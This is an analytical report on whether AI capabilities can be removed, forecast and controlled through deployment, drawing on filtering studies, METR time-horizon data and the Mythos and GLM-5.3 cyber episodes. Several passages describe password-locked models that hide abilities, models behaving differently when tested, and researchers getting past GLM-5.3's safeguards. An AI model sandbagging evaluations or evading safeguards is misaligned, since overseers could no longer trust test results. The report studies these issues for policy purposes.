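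Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on a kind of model that learns from protein sequences instead of text, and removed viral proteins from the training data. Two other groups looked for more precise ways to filter text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to cutting the compute only about thirtyfold.

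In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) kept all the training text but controlled which parts of the model learned from it. They gave the model a small extra module for each sensitive field. Virology texts, for example, always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model. The developer could later switch off that module and remove most of the model's knowledge of virology. One training run could produce many versions of a model, with different fields switched on for different users.

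| Experiment | Parameters | What the model lost | What it kept | How lasting the loss was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Knowledge related to biological weapons | General knowledge | Withstood 305 million tokens of retraining |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Biology and other subjects | About ten times as resistant as unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language | General text and common programming languages | Withstood half a million tokens about as well as filtering |
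| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Skill with viral proteins | Skill with other proteins | Reversed for less than $80 |

In the three later sets of experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. That is encouraging, but even the 6.9-billion-parameter models are more than 200 times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, filtering reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations mainly for retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. It had almost no effect for the family that includes influenza, a far more likely source of the next pandemic.

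### Facts and skills

Filtering training data worked for biological knowledge, but other researchers who filtered out toxic and harmful text did not get reliably safer models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training texts, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

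Hacking is a skill and not a tendency, but a model doesn't need a small set of special texts to learn it. By contrast, only a few papers describe the mutations that allowed a strain of bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. Scientists learned about those mutations from experiments, and a model that had never seen the papers would struggle to work them out from general biology. A model could find the OpenBSD flaw from general programming knowledge, such as how computers subtract numbers and what happens when a program writes to the wrong address. It would still have that knowledge if a developer deleted everything about hacking from its training data. The developer would have to delete the programming texts too, and then few companies would want the model.

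The experiments by Roland and colleagues do not show otherwise, even though one of their removable modules held cybersecurity knowledge. That module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted the wording of similar papers. The shared part of the model still learned from ordinary code. Nobody tested whether removing the module made the model worse at exploiting flaws, and models this small probably couldn't exploit them anyway. Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats offensive and defensive hacking as an unsolved case of this problem. It also leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has approved as harmless.

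Facts may not stay easy to remove. A model with a search engine can look up what it never learned, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A stronger model might also reconstruct missing facts by reasoning. The protein experiments suggest this is not happening yet, at least in small specialized models, because models trained without data on a family of viruses did not pick up the missing skill from other families. In mathematics, though, models already discover things that were not in any text, such as the attack on HAWK. Such discoveries should come more slowly in biology, because many of its facts come only from experiments.

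### Could a rival check?

If two governments agreed to remove an ability from their models, an inspector could question the other side's model, but wrong answers would not prove that the ability was gone. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what a determined user could get out of a model. A developer could also train a model to fail unless the question contained a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 and found that a little further training on good examples often restored the hidden ability. Inspectors would therefore want to retrain the model themselves, but they would need a copy of it, and no government would give one to a rival.

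They could ask to see the training data instead. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways for a developer to prove which data it had used to train a particular model. This could expose a company's most valuable secrets, and it would not rule out a second model trained on everything.

Even a genuine removal would be easy to reverse. The retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about one eight-millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American state laws, so monitoring for large training runs would not detect it. Removable modules make reversal even easier. Roland and colleagues fully restored an ability by changing a single setting from zero to one. An army could show inspectors a model with the module switched off, then switch it back on after they left.

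Filtering is thus a poor way for powerful states to restrain each other, because they have the scientists, data and money to restore whatever they removed. It is more useful for keeping dangerous knowledge from people who lack these resources, and rival governments may share that aim. They could also check on each other to some extent when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. Chinese and American scientists could retrain each other's published models as much as they liked to see whether those models could help design a pathogen. They could not run such tests on a model that the other country's military kept for hunting submarines.

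## Whether capabilities can be foreseen and measured

The United States had deployed land-based missiles with several warheads for more than twenty years when it agreed to ban them in START II, so the negotiators knew what they were giving up. Negotiators who want to limit an AI capability have to describe it before it arrives, because a developer may publish a model that has it soon after it arrives, and nobody can recall the copies. A treaty about capabilities therefore depends on forecasts, and later on tests that show when a model has exceeded the treaty's limits.

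### Sudden abilities and harsh grading

In 2022 such forecasts looked close to hopeless. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked. These abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

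Even developers can misjudge what a model's design is capable of. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the grading created the jumps. Let *p* be the probability that a model gets one token right, and suppose *p* rises smoothly as models grow. If a correct answer has *L* tokens and the grader accepts only a perfect one, the model's score is roughly *p*ᴸ. For a ten-step task, like the exploit in the earlier example, the formula gives these results.

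| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | about 3 percent |
| 0.9 | 1 | about 35 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | about 60 percent |

Testers who count only perfect answers see an ability appear suddenly, even when the number of wrong steps has been falling steadily. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that succeeds 3 percent of the time will, more often than not, fail every question on a 20-question test, and the tester will conclude that it cannot do the task.

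Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump disappeared, and when they used more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. They could even make image-processing networks, which nobody had thought prone to sudden jumps, appear to jump by grading them harshly.

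Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they doubted that it explained everything. Some later work supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answers on two large exams. This is a smooth measure, yet it stayed flat until the models reached a certain level in training, then began to climb. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains most of the early examples of sudden gains, but not all of them.

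### No partial credit in war

All-or-nothing grading is often right for a weapon. An exploit that gets nine steps right and fails at the tenth does not open the rival's network. Mythos Preview's exploits worked, however smoothly the skill behind them had grown. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, was therefore too hopeful for arms control when it took the work of Schaeffer and colleagues to mean that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

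The hunt for mobile missile launchers is similar. An attacker has to spot a launcher, tell it from a decoy, keep track of it and hit it before it moves. If each stage works 70 percent of the time, and failures are independent, a country with 100 launchers would have 76 left after an attack. It would have 48 left if each stage worked 85 percent of the time, and 19 if each worked 95 percent of the time. Improvements that looked routine to the attacker's engineers would therefore remove most of the other country's deterrent.

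A stage that AI cannot improve limits the damage. If the missiles still arrive in time in only 70 percent of cases, while the other stages succeed in 95 percent, about 40 launchers survive. An analyst who knew the figure for each stage could foresee the danger years ahead, but armed forces keep these figures secret. The country with the launchers may have to guess from public tests of commercial models, which don't measure them.

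### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers also want to forecast what a large training run will produce, because the run is expensive. They can accurately predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, because loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. But treaties would concern particular tasks, and loss predicts performance on those much less reliably than compute predicts loss.

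*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. Scores closely followed such a curve on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On some of the others, models got worse as loss fell, improved and then got worse, or improved abruptly. Scores on other tasks showed no trend or were too noisy.

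Small changes in an experiment could also change the result. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a reading test, one study found no trend because its models were too similar. A government that relied on such forecasts would have to trust experimental choices that specialists make differently.

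The finding is limited because Lourie and colleagues drew on only two research projects, and many of the models were small by current standards. They think better methods may overcome the difficulty. A task without a neat curve may also be roughly predictable, which is sometimes enough for planning. But a treaty that names one ability needs a forecast for that ability, and on this evidence a reliable one is unlikely.

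### Tasks measured in human hours

Other forecasters ignore compute and extend trends over time. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record how long they take. The researchers then run the model about eight times on each task and fit a curve that relates its success to the human time. One can write the curve as

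*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and β shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

The horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50 percent success rate to define it. Assuming for simplicity that β is 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on six-hour tasks. If the curve holds that far, it succeeds 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try again the next day, but not for a general planning to disarm a nuclear power.

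*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check.

The trend has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extending the historical rate from one hour in March 2025 gives about 7 hours for November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found on its harder tasks. Epoch AI connects the change with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But Greenblatt also noted, reassuringly for anyone who hopes to plan a year ahead, that progress in 2025 involved no very large jumps, even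 though companies had greatly scaled up their training.

### Why measurement is getting harder

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how little even a specialist could conclude from the February result.

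The 95 percent confidence interval for that result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test that a model nearly completes cannot show how much more the model could do. Testers need longer tasks, but paying experts to spend a week on each one is expensive, so testers often estimate the human time instead of measuring it.

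Small technical decisions then begin to matter. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' horizons by less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if the times humans take to complete the tasks were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the slope of the trend.

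The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Work that needs judgment is even harder to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, so abilities that depend on judgment may improve more slowly or less regularly.

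Results from real workplaces are lower too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 percent success, extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday work is messier than a test with clear instructions. The gap is a reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that an army could hand over to a model.

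Measurements of the AI capabilities that matter for strategic stability are best where the answer is easy to check. An exploit, for example, either works or fails. A navy could check a submarine-hunting program against the positions of its own submarines, but it would be unlikely to publish the results. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a model gives sound advice about a rival's intentions in a crisis.

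### What a finished model can still gain

A test measures how a model performs with the instructions and tools the testers gave it, and other people may get better results from the same model. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and a version of GPT-3 went from solving about 18 percent of one problem set to about 79 percent, with no change to the model itself. An earlier finding that the model was bad at arithmetic would have partly reflected the prompt.

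Wei and colleagues found that some of these techniques help only larger models. Prompting for intermediate steps worked better than asking ordinary questions only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Further training to follow instructions made models below roughly a tenth of that size worse, but improved the larger ones. A tester who sees no benefit from a technique on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that it won't help a large one.

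Tools can matter as much as instructions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The earlier model, which gets each step right 70 percent of the time, completes 3 percent of ten-step tasks. A tool could show it when a step has failed and let it try again. This might be an ordinary program for running code and reading the error messages. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the model's accuracy per step rises to 91 percent, because a step fails only when both attempts do, and the model completes 39 percent of the tasks. With a third independent attempt, it completes 76 percent.

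Even a little further training can add more abilities. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's earlier tasks, points out that a developer could raise its model's result by training it on problems like those in the test. The post counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the model's measured horizon. An army could likewise train a model on problems from its own work, and would gain an ability that the public version never showed.

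A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, even if its developer has not tried to remove any abilities. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A treaty could require testers to try hard to draw out a model's abilities, using good tools and some further training of the model, and to assume that the owner will get somewhat better results. How much better would be a guess, which would need revising whenever somebody invented a new technique.

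### Uncertainty as a cause of war

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist whose paper opens the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this kind of ignorance is the main danger. "Uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation," Kreps writes. Governments that cannot tell what a rival's AI can do, or whether it is for defence, will assume the worst, and each will respond to the other's preparations with its own. Kreps compares the years before artificial general intelligence with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. Kreps concludes, unusually, that a quick and fairly open race would be safer than a slow and secret one.

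METR's numbers show how this could happen. Suppose two rival governments have identical models, each with a time horizon between 5.3 and 66 hours. If each cautiously assumes the low figure for its own model and the high figure for its rival's, each will believe it is behind by a factor of 12, or 13 months at the current doubling time. Both would then feel pressure to catch up even though their models are equally capable.

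Kreps argues that published test results and visible signs of how much compute a country uses would let others follow its progress without full disclosure. Kreps also hopes that advanced AI will help by letting rivals simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a particular move. Kreps admits that a state that shares this information while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

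Fast development makes openness harder. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, notes that outside testers once had months with some new models before release, but by 2025 typically had days or weeks. A faster race therefore leaves everyone knowing less about each model. Commercial rivalry also encourages secrecy. Anthropic gave evaluators unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. An army is unlikely to show an enemy the kind of evidence that a company withholds from its competitors.

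Better knowledge can also be dangerous when it reveals that one side is weak. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States was in nuclear weapons. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year, and many historians think one motive was to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed. Uncertainty probably made several Cold War crises worse, but this one came after the nuclear balance had become unusually clear. Kreps's argument is most persuasive for rivals who are roughly equal and do not know it.

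### Categories with a review date

A defender of capability categories can accept that nobody will foresee every ability and still think the broad trend is predictable enough to base categories on. On this view, negotiators should write categories and plan to revise them often.

The doubling time gives some idea of how often revisions would be needed. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and 1.8-fold in three months. After the Skripal poisoning in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months, until June 2020, to bring new entries for Novichok agents into force. In that time, a time horizon would grow about 180-fold. Diplomats would be unlikely to ratify a new text every quarter, so they would have to leave the revisions to a technical body.

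Negotiators could also allow for surprise by setting the line well below the ability they fear. Suppose they worry about models that can do a certain kind of attack planning that takes people 200 hours, and they set the line at 20 hours. If the trend holds, they get about a year's warning. If the measured horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the warning is between 8 and 16 months, which is still a useful forecast even though nobody knows the exact level.

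The trend may not hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded in its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Another doubling of speed would cut the year's warning to six months. Negotiators also cannot predict from a general trend which military task a model will learn next, so they would still have to choose which tasks to watch and might choose wrongly.

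Frequent review looks workable for AI-assisted hacking, where testers can set new problems and computers can check the answers. It would work less well for finding launchers or submarines, because the most realistic tests need secret data, and the governments that hold the data have strong reasons not to share the results. Reviewers could test the latest commercial models every three months, but they would have to guess how much capability an army had added to its own copies.

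## Whether deployment decides the effect of a capability

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous skill from a model can still choose who can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with models that find and exploit software flaws, and the results are the best evidence so far about how much such choices matter. Most of it concerns crime and espionage, but a rival could use the same skill against a nuclear command network.

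### Defenders first

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, which it launched on April 7, 2026, to repair important software before attackers had an equally good tool. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for running the model. About 50 organizations joined at first, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that about 150 more from over 15 countries joined later.

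They found flaws quickly. By May 22, they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and write a report, and then a maintainer has to write the patch. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

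Garrity (2026) gives a later count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and examined Anthropic's public records nearly five months into the project.

| Flaws in open-source software, all severities | May 22 | Around the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by Anthropic's count | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
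| Patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last row has two figures because Anthropic's ledger listed 202 repairs and its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile them. Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of the flaws found. At about 23 patches a week, the pace implied by that figure, maintainers would need another year and a half to deal with the reports they already had. But many of the findings matter less than the totals suggest. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

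In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In May Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw so that attackers cannot use it. By the end of August that period had run out for everything it had reported in May. But the open-source figures leave out much of the benefit, because companies can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is generally available, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

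### The public version

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, which is in that class. Fable 5's safeguards pass risky cyber requests to a weaker model, but its weights still contain the cyber skills. Because the safeguards run on Anthropic's computers, a thief who copied the weights would get those skills without the safeguards.

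Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, but about 200 Glasswing firms kept their access, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reports that more than 50 security leaders asked the government to lift the restrictions because they thought the order hampered defence. Some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

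The same model was on public sale on Tuesday and withdrawn on Friday. This was a clean change in deployment, but it was too sudden and too early in the model's life to reveal much about the effect on attacks. It may have affected buyers more. Senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that unpredictable American rules would make Chinese models more attractive, since anyone can download those models and no government can switch them off.

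OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It said its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### How much better the model was

Limiting access to Mythos Preview could achieve little if other available models were just as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared models in June by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

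Those seven months also roughly limit what Anthropic could achieve by itself. If the trend held, another company would have had an equally good model by about November, whatever Anthropic decided in April.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The two models' scores differed clearly on newer, harder tests.

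This answers the point about scores better than the point about catastrophe. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, and nothing dramatic had happened by June. Perhaps its exploits were not good enough to change what criminals could do, or OpenAI's safeguards stopped criminals from using it, or criminals were slow to take it up. One launch is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

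Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the organizations had also just received a great deal of money to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It produced five findings, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The main advantage of Mythos Preview may be that it raises fewer false alarms, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Fewer false alarms matter a good deal when the work is limited by how fast people can check findings.

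Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. In one exercise, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, but later completed that exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

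The test networks were easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A military command network should be well defended, so these results provide little direct evidence about the danger to nuclear forces.

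### How long a head start lasts

In August, Z.ai waited two weeks before letting anyone download GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly done this before. It also reports that Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and screened risky requests.

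In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the protections on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Still, people who download a model can skip outside screening and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

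Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had a little under five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at exploits. Broader measures suggest that closed models typically lead open-weight models, which anyone can download, by about as long or slightly longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

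How much a lead of this length helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. In a made-up example, attackers who got the model today could exploit 1,000 flaws, and defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Head start | Flaws left if defenders fix 10 percent a month | Flaws left if they fix 30 percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 729 | 343 |
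| 6 months | 531 | 118 |

In this example, a three-month head start with fast repairs is worth more than a six-month one with slow repairs. The developer controls only the length of the head start, and only until someone else catches up. Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

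A security fix can also help attackers until users receive it. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it releases the updated browser, and a fix gives a skilled reader a good idea of what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Delivering fixes quickly now matters more than it did when only a few experts could turn them into attacks.

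By late June, Uren thought governments could no longer keep such abilities from bad actors (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

The damage was slow to appear. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's file, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws, which people called Black October, came next, followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models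 & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it".

Lambert's first argument was stronger than it may now look. Defenders make some of the disclosures, so a surge in them can mean that software is getting safer, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 contributed to the Binance theft. But a month was a short time for a disaster to develop. Criminals have to choose victims, get into their networks and find a way to profit, and a better exploit speeds up only part of that.

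### What a rival government sees

Anthropic saw Glasswing as putting defenders ahead of attackers, but a Chinese official would have noticed that it also put American companies ahead of Chinese ones. In June the US government made that distinction explicit by ordering Anthropic to exclude foreigners, and press reports revealed that the NSA had been using Mythos 5.

The official could take some comfort from the patches, because Chinese banks and ministries also use open-source software and can install the free repairs as easily as anyone else. The flaws Anthropic had not yet reported are more worrying. At the end of August, about 23,000 of its findings were missing from its public ledger. Many were probably minor or mistaken, and there is no sign that the company gave the list to American spies. But Beijing has no way to check, and a private list of unrepaired flaws in the world's software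 would be useful to any attacker. Faster reporting would make users safer and give rivals less to fear.

Rumours can add to the suspicion. Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The agency has not confirmed this. Warner was arguing for earlier testing of new models, but a foreign analyst could reasonably wonder what Mythos would do to their own country's systems.

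Outsiders can see a public release but not how an intelligence agency uses its copy of a model, even if Anthropic publishes every rule about who may use its models. A safeguard that stops customers from writing exploits does not reassure a government that expects the NSA to have a version without it. The obvious response for that government is to build a similar model. If a Chinese company then releases such a model publicly, as Z.ai did, the American head start ends and criminals get the model too.

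A country that fears losing contact with its missiles could be most frightened during the months when only its rival has the better model, even if the rival spends that time entirely on repairs.

### Weaknesses that take years to fix

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld discoveries as well as a model. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

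*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company agreed. VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the agency is considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work.

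Delay is more useful here than it was for Firefox, because a browser maker can send out a patch within days, but changing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years changing their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them once a method for breaking the encryption exists.

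But secrecy is unlikely to last that long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

It may also have alarmed other governments. They have learned that the US government knows of weaknesses they cannot examine, but not how long it has known. A cautious government would have to assume that the NSA is already trying to use them. The companies had good reasons to withhold the dates and methods, which might help a rival repeat the work. But here a careful release decision protects the public and still leaves a rival more suspicious.

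### Release or capability

Anthropic chose who used Mythos Preview first and gave those users almost five months. In that time well-funded companies could repair much of their own software, but most open-source projects needed longer. Some of the repairs would have happened under any release plan, because Glasswing also paid for a search that older models could have partly done. Since the end of August, the capability has mattered more than Anthropic's decisions, because attackers can download something close to it. Deployment seems to have set the order and the timing, and the capability and the speed of repair will probably decide most of the rest.

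This judgment rests on one case. A better test would compare open-source projects that Glasswing scanned early with similar projects that it never reached, and count confirmed break-ins through each group's flaws before and after GLM-5.3 became available. Suppose each group started at 10 break-ins a month. If the number rises to 12 for the scanned projects and 30 for the others, the head start prevented most of the new harm. If both rise to 30, the head start achieved very little. If neither rises, the capability was less dangerous than people feared, or something else is holding attackers back.

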